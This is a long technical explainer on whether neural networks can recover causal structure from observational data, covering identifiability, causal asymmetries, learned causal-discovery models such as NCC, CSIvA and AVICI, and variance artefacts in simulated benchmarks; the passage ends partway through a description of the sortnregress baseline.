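# Whether neural networks recover causal structure from statistical biases in training data

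## Causal structure and what data alone can show

A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The fit depends on statistical regularities, meaning which things occur together in the examples and how often. Causal structure, by contrast, concerns which things produce which others, and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of them. Causes affect statistical regularities, and under some conditions a researcher can infer the causes from those regularities. Whether neural networks do the same matters in practice because a network that relies on a regularity that is merely convenient may go wrong when conditions change. "Recovering causal structure" can also mean several different achievements, and a result about one is often mistaken for a result about another.

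### Rain and umbrellas

On a certain street it rains on 30% of days. The umbrellas are open on 90% of rainy days and on 10% of dry ones, when people use them against the sun. (For simplicity, either all of them are open or none.)

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. The street needs two:

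rain := N₁

umbrellas := f(rain, N₂)

N₁ is a random draw that gives "rain" with probability 0.3. N₂ stands for whatever else affects the umbrellas, such as forgetfulness or strong sun. The sign := marks an assignment: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation can't be rearranged as in algebra. The rule in each line is a *mechanism*. The *causal graph* is a diagram of the model with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the only arrow is rain → umbrellas. Definitions of such models differ slightly. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) requires the noise terms to be independent of one another, which amounts to assuming that no hidden common cause links the variables. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) allows dependent noise.

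An *intervention* is an outside change to one mechanism that leaves the others alone. The simplest kind replaces a variable's equation with a constant. If a film crew opens every umbrella on the street, the second line becomes "umbrellas := open" and the first line does not change. This is usually written do(umbrellas = open). *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) uses this notation to define causation. X causes Y if setting X to some value gives Y a different distribution from setting X to some other value.

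Now suppose that someone only watches the street and keeps a record. Such a record is *observational data*, as opposed to *interventional data*, which people collect while something outside the system is setting or disturbing a variable. After enough days the record settles to these proportions:

| | Umbrellas open | Umbrellas closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Dry | 0.07 | 0.63 |

A rival theory holds that umbrellas cause rain, and that they open on 34% of days for causes other than rain. Rain then follows with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, when umbrellas are open, and with probability 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05, when they are closed. Multiplying these probabilities out gives exactly the four numbers in the table, so more observations of the same kind would not favour either theory.

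The film crew could find the direction of causation in about a week by opening every umbrella. This would leave the chance of rain at 0.3 if rain causes umbrellas, but raise it to 0.79 if umbrellas cause rain. Everyone knows the chance would stay at 0.3, but that knowledge comes from outside the table. The direction of the arrow is not *identifiable* from these data, meaning that even unlimited samples, together with the stated assumptions, do not determine it.

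Two variables can also be correlated when neither causes the other. Mooij and colleagues mention the correlation, across countries, between the number of breeding storks and the number of human births, for which the size of the country is an obvious common cause. Selection can also make independent variables dependent. A mechanic who sees only cars that fail to start will find that those with good batteries are more likely to have broken starters, although the two are unrelated in cars at large.

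### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. "How likely is rain, given that I see open umbrellas?" is a question about association, and the answer is 0.79. "How likely is rain if I open the umbrellas?" is about intervention, and the answer is 0.3.

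A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Suppose it rained yesterday and the umbrellas were open. Would they have been open had the day been dry? *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) gives the standard calculation in three steps: infer the noise from what occurred, replace the mechanism in question, then run the model forward with the inferred noise. This requires the full equation for the umbrellas. Let the noise N₂ be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the umbrellas open in rain when N₂ is below 0.9 and on dry days when it is below 0.1. Since the umbrellas were open in yesterday's rain, N₂ was below 0.9. Had the day been dry, they would have been open only if N₂ was below 0.1. Given that N₂ was below 0.9, the probability of this is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

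But the answer changes if the equation instead has the umbrellas open on dry days when N₂ is *above* 0.9. They still open on 10% of dry days, so every observation and experiment gives the same results as before. Yet the counterfactual probability is now zero, because no value of N₂ opens the umbrellas in both kinds of weather. Even perfect experimental data therefore cannot determine this probability.

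When there are hidden causes, the levels can give opposite answers about whether something helps or harms. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and physicians mostly give a drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one were, 40% would. On average, the drug lowers survival. It looks beneficial in the records because physicians mostly gave it to patients who could benefit. A further, counterfactual result is that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug.

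Bareinboim and colleagues proved that gaps like these are the norm. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that observational data leave some interventional questions open for every structural causal model, and that interventional data leave some counterfactual questions open for almost every one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

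Neural networks get no exemption. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, studied structural causal models whose mechanisms are themselves neural networks. For any true causal model with finitely many discrete variables and no causal loops, they showed, some such network model matches it at all three levels. So capacity is not the obstacle. The trouble is that many other network models match the true one on observational data and differ from it about interventions, and a perfect fit to the observations does not favour the right one. (Pearl's own conclusion, that deep learning from observations alone will never answer questions about interventions, is a stronger claim about what prediction can teach.)

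Bareinboim and colleagues are explicit that the theorem does not rule out causal inference in general. Observational data combined with assumptions can identify a great deal about causal structure. When a network seems to have extracted causal structure from passive data, the questions are which assumption made this possible and whether it holds outside the experiment.

### A third variable

One way to learn more about causal structure is to measure more variables. If we add clouds to the street example, the graph becomes clouds → rain → umbrellas. Clouds and open umbrellas go together, but once we know whether it is raining, knowing about the clouds doesn't help us predict the umbrellas any better. The graph implies this *conditional independence*, which we can check in observational data.

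Unfortunately, the reversed chain clouds ← rain ← umbrellas and the fork clouds ← rain → umbrellas imply the same independence as the original chain, and no other. Graphs that imply the same set of conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*, and no test of independence can tell them apart. In the fourth arrangement, clouds → rain ← umbrellas, however, clouds and umbrellas would be unrelated overall but would become related once we looked only at rainy days, like the battery and the starter at the mechanic's. Data can therefore rule out the fourth graph but none of the other three.

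An experiment on the middle variable distinguishes those three structures. If someone could make it rain, only the umbrellas would change in the original chain, only the clouds in the reversed chain, and both in the fork.

Identifying even the equivalence class requires assumptions. One is that there are no hidden common causes. Another, called *faithfulness*, is that the variables show no independences beyond those the graph implies. Two causal paths that cancel exactly would violate it. Schölkopf and colleagues also note that conditional independence is known to be hard to test in finite samples. With only two variables, there are no conditional independences to test, because each involves at least three variables.

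### When conditions change

A change in the surroundings can also help identify causal structure. Suppose the wet season arrives and the chance of rain doubles to 0.6, while people's umbrella habits stay the same.

| | Before | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P(umbrellas open, given rain) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(umbrellas open, given dry) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(umbrellas open) | 0.34 | 0.58 |
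| P(rain, given umbrellas open) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| P(rain, given umbrellas closed) | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Between seasons, only one number changes in the top three rows, which describe the street in the causal direction, while every number changes in the bottom three, which describe it backwards. Both descriptions fit equally well within either season alone, but comparing the seasons shows a difference between them.

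Schölkopf and colleagues trace this to a principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, which says that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Their example is altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both. The temperature expected at a given altitude should therefore carry over between the countries, but the altitude expected at a given temperature should not. They also propose the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which says that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms rather than all of them.

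This is an assumption about the world, and someone could reject it. The theory that umbrellas cause rain still fits both seasons if all three of its numbers shifted at once by just the right amounts. That would be a coincidence, which counts against the theory. But real mechanisms don't always change separately. A city that expects a wet season might leave free umbrellas at bus stops, and then the weather and the umbrella habit would both change for a shared reason.

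### Three meanings of "statistical bias"

Writers who say that a network exploits a "statistical bias" in its training data may mean any of three things, with very different implications.

A *causal asymmetry* is a statistical difference between cause and effect that follows from stated assumptions about how data arise. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus a coin flip that counts as 0 or 1. Y is then a function of X plus noise that is independent of X. X cannot be written as a function of Y plus independent noise, because the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, but if Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4. If we can justifiably assume that an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, we can therefore infer the causal direction from the frequencies, without a third variable or an experiment. This fails in some cases, notably when the relation is linear and both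 the cause and the noise are Gaussian. On 100 real cause-effect pairs, Mooij and colleagues found that a leading method of this type chose the right direction 63% of the time, ±10 points. This is encouraging, but the low end of that range is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A *simulation artefact* is a pattern in synthetic data that reveals the causal graph only because of how the data were generated. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) examined the common practice of simulating an effect as a multiple of its cause plus independent noise. If the multiple is 1.5 and the cause and the noise each have variance 1, the effect has variance 3.25, so the rule "the variable that varies less is the cause" gives the right answer. Recording the cause in centimetres instead of metres raises its variance to 10,000, and the rule then gives the opposite answer, although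 nothing about the system has changed. The distinction between simulation artefacts and causal asymmetries is not perfectly sharp, since an argument from variances would be legitimate for anyone who could justify the scale of measurement, but for most real data nobody can.

A *spurious correlation* helps predict the target in the training data but doesn't come from a cause of the target, and it may not hold in other data. Stork numbers predict births reasonably well across the countries in the data, but they would predict births poorly in a country that drained its marshes and lost its storks. A model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has learned a *shortcut*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the two terms because a spurious correlation is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a property of the model. The standard example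 is an image classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds by the background.

A causal asymmetry can give a network information about causal direction as long as the assumption behind it holds. A network that relies on an artefact answers correctly on the benchmark but unreliably outside it. A spurious correlation lets a network predict the target well for a while, but it contains no information about causal direction.

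### What would count as recovery

Researchers have used at least five tests of whether a network has recovered causal structure. The street example roughly illustrates what each test requires.

| Test | A pass, for rain and umbrellas |
|---|---|
| Naming the direction | The output is "rain → umbrellas" |
| Adapting quickly | A few days of the wet season are enough to refit the model |
| Staying accurate under shift | Predictions remain good in the wet season without refitting |
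| Representing the graph internally | The arrow can be read off the network's internal activations |
| Answering questions about interventions | The chance of rain after the film crew opens the umbrellas comes out at 0.3 |

A model that gives the right distribution for every intervention also gives the causal direction, because Mooij and colleagues define a cause in terms of those distributions. Knowing the direction, however, is not enough to predict the effects of interventions. The arrow alone does not determine the figure 0.9, and a program that sorts simulated variables by variance can name every direction correctly without being able to compute any effect. Correct answers to only some intervention questions are weak evidence of causal knowledge in a language model, since its training text may have contained those answers.

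Internal representation is a separate matter from both. Researchers usually test for it with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) therefore considers it an important check to alter the representation and see whether the output changes. A network could also answer questions about the street correctly from a stored table of questions and answers, without containing anything like a graph.

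The test of quick adaptation depends on which probability changes. When the probability of rain changes, one number must be relearned in the causal description and three in the backward description. Suppose instead that people start opening umbrellas by lottery, on 34% of days, whatever the weather. In the causal description, the probabilities of umbrellas with and without rain both become 0.34. In the backward description, the overall probability of umbrellas stays at 0.34, but the probabilities of rain with and without umbrellas both become 0.3. Two numbers must be relearned in each description, so the count no longer favours the true direction.

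Accuracy under shift is perhaps the easiest test to read too much into. The crude rule "if the umbrellas are open, it is raining" infers the cause from the effect. It is right on 90% of days before the wet season (0.27 + 0.63) and on 90% of days during it (0.54 + 0.36), so it is perfectly robust by the standard of that shift. Under the umbrella lottery, however, it is right on 56% of days, which is worse than always guessing "dry".

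The same thing happens with real data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used only the likely causes of the target with models that used every available feature, on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The models with every feature were more accurate in new domains on all 16 tasks. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the relation between many of the non-causal features and the target barely changed across domains in those datasets, so using them carried little risk. In their own simulation, the model with every feature predicted better while the non-causal relation held, and the purely causal model predicted better once that relation reversed sign. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest,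 since Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features did better only when the shift was strong.

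## Networks trained on labelled examples of cause and effect

Naming the direction of causation is the least demanding of the five tests, and researchers have trained networks on it directly. They show a network thousands of datasets, each labelled with the correct direction, then give it a new dataset without a label. This can only work if the new dataset contains a causal asymmetry.

### Testing the residuals

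The die and the coin flip were an example of an *additive noise model*, Y := f(X) + N, with N independent of X. With real data nobody knows f, so f also has to be estimated from the data. The usual procedure, which Mooij and colleagues describe, fits one curve that predicts Y from X and another that predicts X from Y. For each curve, it computes the residuals, which are the gaps between the actual and predicted values, and measures how strongly they depend on the input. It then picks as the cause whichever input its residuals depend on less.

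Suppose X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and Y := X² + N, where N is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. The best prediction of Y from X is X², which leaves a residual of ±0.25 whatever the value of X. When predicting X from Y, positive and negative values of X are equally common at every value of Y, so the best prediction is always 0 and the residual is X itself. That residual is 0 when Y is near 0, ±1 when Y is near 1, and ±2 when Y is near 4. Because its size depends on Y, the procedure correctly picks X → Y.

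The correlation between X and Y in this example is exactly zero. Even a nonzero correlation would not show which variable is the cause, because the correlation of X with Y equals that of Y with X. Rescaling both variables to mean 0 and variance 1 removes any difference in their means and variances, so any remaining clue must lie in finer details of the distribution's shape.

Linear Gaussian pairs have no finer details to use. Let Y := X + N, where X and N are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Fitting in reverse gives X = 0.5Y + M, where M has variance 0.5. M is uncorrelated with Y, because least-squares fitting always makes it so, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Both directions therefore pass the residual test perfectly, and both describe the same distribution. (Someone who knew that the two random terms had equal variances could still choose,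 since the reverse model needs variances of 2 and 0.5. But that is knowledge about the scale of measurement.)

Such ties are rare among additive noise models. If the relation is non-linear, or the noise is not Gaussian, usually only one direction fits. Mooij and colleagues then infer that this direction is the causal one, but they call that step an empirical assumption, because Y could cause X through a mechanism that happens to fit an additive noise model only from X to Y. They also assume no hidden common cause, no selection and no feedback.

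The Tübingen pairs, a collection of 100 real cause-effect pairs, are the standard test of whether results from simulations hold for real data. In each pair, such as age and hourly wage, people already know which variable is the cause. The collection had grown to 108 pairs by the time of *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023).

The benchmark is effectively smaller than 100 pairs, because the pairs came from only 37 datasets. Several of them, for example, match the age of the same abalones with different measures of their weight. Mooij and colleagues weighted the pairs so that each dataset counted once. Having compared 37 methods, they estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant. They also found that a very crude rule did fairly well on the real pairs. It picks the variable with the larger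 standard deviation relative to its range as the cause. On simulated data, it was no better than chance. Nobody has a good explanation for its success on the real pairs, which is a reason to be cautious about any other method that scores well on them.

### Direction as a classification task

A researcher can let a classifier find whatever asymmetries are useful, instead of picking one and designing a test for it. Each training example is an entire dataset, in effect a scatterplot, labelled with its causal direction. Entrants in competitions that Isabelle Guyon organised in 2013 and 2014 worked this way, using statistics they designed by hand. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, gave the approach a theory and automated the choice of statistics.

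Real pairs with known directions are too scarce for training, so they simulated some:

1. Draw values for the cause from a random mixture of Gaussian distributions.
2. Draw a random smooth curve and use it to turn each cause into an effect.
3. Add Gaussian noise of a random size to the effect.
4. Rescale both variables to mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Store the points with the label "first causes second", and store them again with the columns swapped and the opposite label.

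They generated 10,000 such scatterplots of 1,000 points each. The resulting classifier, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) rather than a neural network, gave the right direction for 81.6% of 82 Tübingen pairs. The researchers had chosen the simulator's settings to make the simulated scatterplots resemble the Tübingen ones. They did not use the correct answers to do this, but the method was still fitted to the pairs it was tested on.

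The neural version came a year later, when Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, introduced the Neural Causation Coefficient, or NCC. It has two parts, which train together:

NCC(data) = ψ( average over all points of φ(x, y) )

The first network, φ, turns each point of the scatterplot into a list of numbers. Averaging these lists gives a summary of the scatterplot, which the second network, ψ, turns into a probability that X causes Y. The average doesn't depend on the order of the points, and it works for any number of them. If one of the numbers in φ's list were x²y, its average would measure a lopsidedness that generally changes when X and Y are swapped. Training finds combinations that help tell the two directions apart.

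The simulator was like the earlier one, but the amount of noise could vary along the curve. This time the researchers chose the network's settings using only simulated data. NCC was right on 79% of the Tübingen pairs, compared with 75% for the 2015 method when they reran it on the same version of the collection.

That four-point gap is too small to mean much with so few independent pairs. NCC's 79% is also not directly comparable with the 63% that Mooij and colleagues found for the residual method, since they gave related pairs less weight and NCC's figure appears to be an unweighted share. But 79% is well above 50%, and the network had trained only on abstract random curves. The simplest explanation is that many real pairs resemble the simulated ones closely enough for the same asymmetries to indicate which variable is the cause. NCC may instead rely on something like the range rule, which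 works on these pairs for unknown reasons.

### Causes and effects in photographs

Lopez-Paz and colleagues built NCC to find out whether ordinary collections of photographs contain statistical traces of what causes what in the scenes. By their definition, one kind of object causes the presence of another if removing the first would make the second disappear more often than the other way round. For example, a bridge over a river causes the presence of the cars on it, because the cars would not be there without the bridge.

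No image collection has labels for such relations, so the test was indirect. A car causes the presence of wheels, and wheels are part of the car. Features that an object causes (*anticausal* features) should therefore often lie within the object. The object's context is less predictable, because it contains both causes, such as a road, and effects, such as a shadow. The researchers predicted a link between anticausal features and objects, and little or no link between causal features and context.

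They took about 99,000 photographs containing objects from 20 categories, such as dogs, buses and sofas. An image-recognition network gave each photograph scores on 512 visual features, and a second network scored how likely each category was to be present. For each feature and category, they plotted the two scores against each other across the photographs and ran NCC on the scatterplot. They kept the 1% of features that looked most like causes of the category and the 1% that looked most like its effects. They then blacked out either the object or everything around it to see which change affected each feature's score more.

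In all 20 categories, removing the object changed the anticausal features more than the causal ones. When the researchers used the top 20% of features instead of the top 1%, this was true in 16 categories. They found no consistent relation between causal features and context. When they replaced NCC with ordinary correlation, the pattern disappeared. *Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (2022) later rebuilt NCC and also found higher anticausal scores than causal scores.

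Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and concluded that image collections carry information about causal structure. The calculation treats the 20 categories as independent coin tosses, but they share the same 512 features, many of the same photographs and the same NCC. If the scores of object-like features have a distinctive distribution that NCC happens to label "effect", all 20 categories would come out the same way even without a causal signal. The replication doesn't rule this out. As the researchers acknowledge, two scores computed from the same pixels don't cause each other, so the argument also depends on the asymmetry between real objects surviving the conversion into scores. The experiment shows that NCC's output is related to the difference between objects and context, and a causal explanation is plausible but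 not established.

### From a dataset to a whole graph

With more than two variables, the answer is a graph, and the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Traditional methods search through these graphs. Two systems instead use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to read a dataset and output the graph directly. *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) introduced CSIvA, and *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) introduced AVICI.

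CSIvA's input is a table with one row per variable and one column per sample. An extra row marks each sample as observational or records which variable the experimenter set. The network collects its summary of each variable in an extra column. Its main operation is *attention*, which updates each entry's internal representation using a weighted mix of other entries, with weights computed from their contents. The layers alternate between attention across the variables in the same sample, which can show how the variables relate, and attention across samples of the same variable, which can show how that variable is distributed. A second transformer then writes out the graph as a grid of yes-or-no entries, one for each possible arrow, taking into account the entries it has already written.

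AVICI alternates attention in the same way but predicts all the arrows at once. It computes two vectors for each variable, one for its role as a cause and one for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j depends on how well the cause vector of i matches the effect vector of j, so i → j and j → i can have different probabilities. A penalty discourages loops.

Both systems train on simulated datasets with known graphs, and both use essentially the same loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true graph. An arrow assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if it exists and 2.3 if it doesn't. Ke and colleagues show that a network with unlimited capacity trained this way would output the exact probability of each graph given the dataset, assuming that datasets come from the simulator.

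So a perfectly trained network gives an uncertain answer whenever the data don't determine the direction. Given the rain and umbrella table, and a simulator that produces both causal directions equally often, the right output is 50% for each arrow. AVICI can't express that exactly one arrow exists, because it treats arrows as independent. Two probabilities of 50% therefore also imply a 25% chance of no arrow and a 25% chance of arrows both ways. CSIvA can avoid this problem, since it can write "yes" for the second arrow after writing "no" for the first.

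Ke and colleagues tested CSIvA on three published causal networks that it had not been trained on. Each score is the number of wrong entries in the grid of arrows, so lower is better.

| | Asia | Sachs | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Predicting no arrows at all | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| ENCO, the strongest rival overall | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| CSIvA | 3 | 5 | 10 |

These are good results, but they are only partly evidence about learning from passive data. Although Ke and colleagues call the experiments "sim-to-real", the samples came from running the published networks as simulators, not from measurements. The data also included interventions, and enough interventions on single variables can identify the graph without relying on causal asymmetries. CSIvA's accuracy rose almost steadily as the share of interventional data went from 0 to 100%.

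Lorch and colleagues paid more attention to distribution shift. They trained AVICI on data with Gaussian noise of constant size, then tested it with heavier-tailed noise whose size varied, and with parameters outside the training range. They report that it still performed well and beat existing algorithms, especially on simulated gene-expression data. In these tests, though, the mechanisms were of the same type as in training, either linear or smooth and non-linear.

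### Outside the training family

In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the type of mechanism changes. They used only two variables and purely observational data, the setting where the theory of identifiability is clearest. They trained versions of CSIvA on 15,000 datasets each: one on linear mechanisms only, one on non-linear mechanisms with additive noise, and one on *post-nonlinear* mechanisms, which apply a further distortion after the noise is added.

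Most versions made few errors on new datasets from the family they were trained on, about as few as traditional methods designed for that family. On the other families, the error rate was close to 50%, the same as random guessing. Changing only the noise distribution increased errors in some cases but not others.

Their most informative experiment uses two models that have opposite causal directions but generate the same distribution of data. In the first, Y := −X + N, where X and N both follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This is a linear model with non-Gaussian noise, so a method that assumes linearity can identify its direction. But the same distribution also arises from the non-linear model X := log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M, for suitable choices of Y and M. A network trained on the first model learned to identify X as the cause, and one trained on the second learned to identify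 Y, so each was right about the model that generated its training data. A network trained on equal shares of both did no better than chance, and neither did any network they tested on linear Gaussian data.

This is just what Ke and colleagues' result about the loss predicts, and it settles a question that the early work had left open. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had hoped in 2015 that learning from examples would "greatly reduce the need of explicitly crafting identifiability conditions". Montagna and colleagues conclude that the conditions are still there, in the choice of training data. (The 2015 paper half-concedes this, since it notes that for linear Gaussian pairs the two labels are equally likely given the data.)

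The same study partly remedied this by dividing the same total of 15,000 training datasets among two or three types of mechanism, which cut the error rate on linear and non-linear data from about 50% to about 20%. Training on many noise distributions brought the error rate below 10% in most cases. Montagna and colleagues argue that mixing families rarely creates more ties like the Gumbel pair, because the models with a tie form a negligible set within the broad class that contains all three families. Covering enough cases in training is a harder problem, because there are endless noise distributions, though only a few common types of mechanism. Some traditional methods need no assumption about the noise distribution.

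### Pretrained networks that estimate effects

Work in 2025 and 2026 has moved towards large pretrained networks that users can apply to their own tables without further training. Some, including TabCausal, Arrow and CauScale (all 2026), still recover graphs. The better-known systems, Do-PFN and CausalPFN, estimate the effect of an intervention without recovering a graph. "PFN" stands for *prior-data fitted network*, a network trained on a huge number of simulated datasets so that it can make predictions about a new one in a single pass.

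*Do-PFN* (2025) is trained on data from millions of randomly drawn structural causal models. Each model generates observational data as the input and the outcome of an intervention as the answer to predict. The user doesn't have to supply a graph. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) describes CausalPFN as trained only on simulated data that satisfy *unconfoundedness*, meaning that they include everything needed to correct for common causes of the treatment and the outcome. The records in the drug example violate this assumption because they leave out the symptom that guided the physicians.

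These systems are built for the hardest of the tests that apply here, answering questions about interventions, but an answer doesn't show that the network has identified the causal direction. CausalPFN requires the user to specify which variable is the treatment and which is the outcome. Do-PFN may simply average over the possibilities. Suppose we give an ideal network of this type the umbrella table and ask for the chance of rain if someone opens the umbrellas. If its simulator made both causal directions equally likely, the best answer would be about 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.79, which is a sensible summary of the uncertainty but wrong whichever direction is true.

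*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compared the two systems in settings where the table includes different variables. In the *back-door* setting, the table includes the common causes. In the *front-door* setting, it omits a common cause but includes an intermediate variable that carries the treatment's whole effect, which is enough to calculate that effect by a different method.

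| Error (lower is better) | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Best method designed for the setting | 0.14 | 0.23 |

CausalPFN is more accurate where its training assumption holds, and its error more than doubles where the assumption fails. Do-PFN, which trained on more varied causal models, is about equally accurate in both settings but is not the most accurate in either. Methods that start from the correct assumption are more accurate than both models. The difference between CausalPFN and Do-PFN looks like the trade-off that Montagna and colleagues found with mixtures, at a much larger scale.

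### Assumptions in a simulator

All these networks get their causal knowledge from the simulator. A network learns that a certain shape of scatterplot means "X causes Y" because the simulator labelled it that way thousands of times, and the network will be wrong if the world works differently. Every other method of causal discovery also depends on assumptions. The residual test, for example, assumes additive noise, which the data don't guarantee.

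The reply is correct, and the Gumbel pair shows why engineering cannot remove the need for assumptions. A simulator can even be a better place for them than a statistical test. Biologists can build much of what they know about how genes regulate each other into a simulation, while turning it into a test would be hard. Lorch and colleagues make this a main argument for AVICI.

But the assumption that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise is easier to check than the assumptions built into a simulator. If the residuals clearly depend on the input in both directions, the noise assumption is false for that dataset. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* applies this kind of check to linear models on 99 of the Tübingen pairs, separating those that fit a linear model, those that fit only after adding a hidden common cause, and those that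 probably need a non-linear method. CSIvA has no comparable built-in check. It outputs a graph for any table, and its probabilities are only as reliable as the match between the table and the simulator.

Simulators also contain unintended assumptions. NCC's training curves were splines through four or five random points, and its causes came from mixtures of at most five Gaussians. No one thinks these details describe nature, but a network may rely on any of them that helps it predict the label. One known clue of this kind is that variances in simulated data tend to reveal the causal order, and Montagna and colleagues rescaled all their data to remove it.

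## Simulated data that give the causal order away

Montagna and colleagues had good reason to rescale their data, because in many benchmarks for larger graphs the variances alone reveal most of the causal order. This partly explains the success of some well-known methods.

Real systems with a fully known causal graph are rare, so researchers mostly test their methods on simulated ones. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, generate every variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and compare the method's graph with the true one. If this procedure makes some easily measured quantity correlate with the causal order, a method can score well by using that quantity, even if it can't recover causal graphs when the correlation is absent.

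### Learning a graph by gradient descent

NOTEARS (2018) and GOLEM (2020) learn a graph much as a neural network learns its weights. Both start from a table W that holds one weight for every possible arrow, all set to zero. They then use gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that improves the fit. In the basic versions, W is the whole model and the relations are linear. Later methods replace the linear relations with neural networks.

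NOTEARS minimises the squared error from predicting each variable from the others through W, under the constraint

tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here W∘W is the table with every weight squared, d is the number of variables, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The left-hand side is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. With two variables, and weights a for A → B and b for B → A, it equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. The expression changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can replace a search through separate graphs. GOLEM uses a penalty on cycles instead of a strict constraint, and a Gaussian likelihood instead of the squared error. Its GOLEM-EV version assumes equal noise variances, while GOLEM-NV lets them differ.

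Both methods came close to the true graph on simulated data, even in Gaussian settings where the data should identify only the Markov equivalence class. Reisach and colleagues showed how the scale of the data could explain this. In their simplest case, A → B, with the numbers used earlier, A has variance 1 and B is 1.5A plus noise of variance 1, so B has variance 3.25. The total squared error of each candidate graph is the variance of the variable without a cause, since nothing predicts it, plus the error that remains in the other variable after the best linear prediction.

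| | Error of A → B | Error of B → A |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56 |
| A multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 3.25 + 30.77 = 34.02 |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 |

The true graph has the smaller error in the original units. Changing the units of A reverses the result, and rescaling both variables produces a tie. In general, the true direction has the smaller squared error exactly when the cause varies less than the effect.

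### Why variance follows the causal order

*Varsortability* measures how far the order of the variances agrees with the causal order. Take every directed path in the true graph, meaning every route that follows the arrows from one variable to another. A path scores 1 if the variable at its end has a strictly higher variance than the one at its start, ½ if the variances are equal, and 0 otherwise. Varsortability is the average score. At 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, at 0 it gives a reversed one, and 0.5 is chance level. For example, if the variables in the chain A → B → C have variances 4, 6 and 5, the paths A → B and A → C score 1 and B → C scores 0, so varsortability is 2/3. (The original code counts several paths between the same two variables separately only if they differ in length, as Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent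 SCM Generation*.)

An effect's variance comes from its causes and from its own noise. If it has one cause, with weight w, the cause contributes w² times its own variance, so the effect always varies more than the cause when the absolute value of w is above 1. Researchers commonly draw that absolute value uniformly between 0.5 and 2, and two thirds of this range lies above 1. The noise can make the effect vary more even when the weight is smaller. When the cause has no causes of its own, the effect varies more with a probability above 93%.

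The growth also compounds along a chain. The average of w² over this range is 1.75, so if each noise term has variance 1, the expected variance is 1 for the first variable, 2.75 for the second, 5.8 for the third, and about 358 for the tenth.

In the linear graphs that Reisach and colleagues simulated, varsortability averaged above 0.94. With non-linear mechanisms, some of them small random neural networks, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.97. Varsortability was 0.57 on the real protein measurements behind the Sachs network. Ke and colleagues used that network only to simulate data.

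### A baseline that only sorts

To see how far this pattern alone could carry a method, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude one, *sortnregress*:

1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Regress each variable on all those before it, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.
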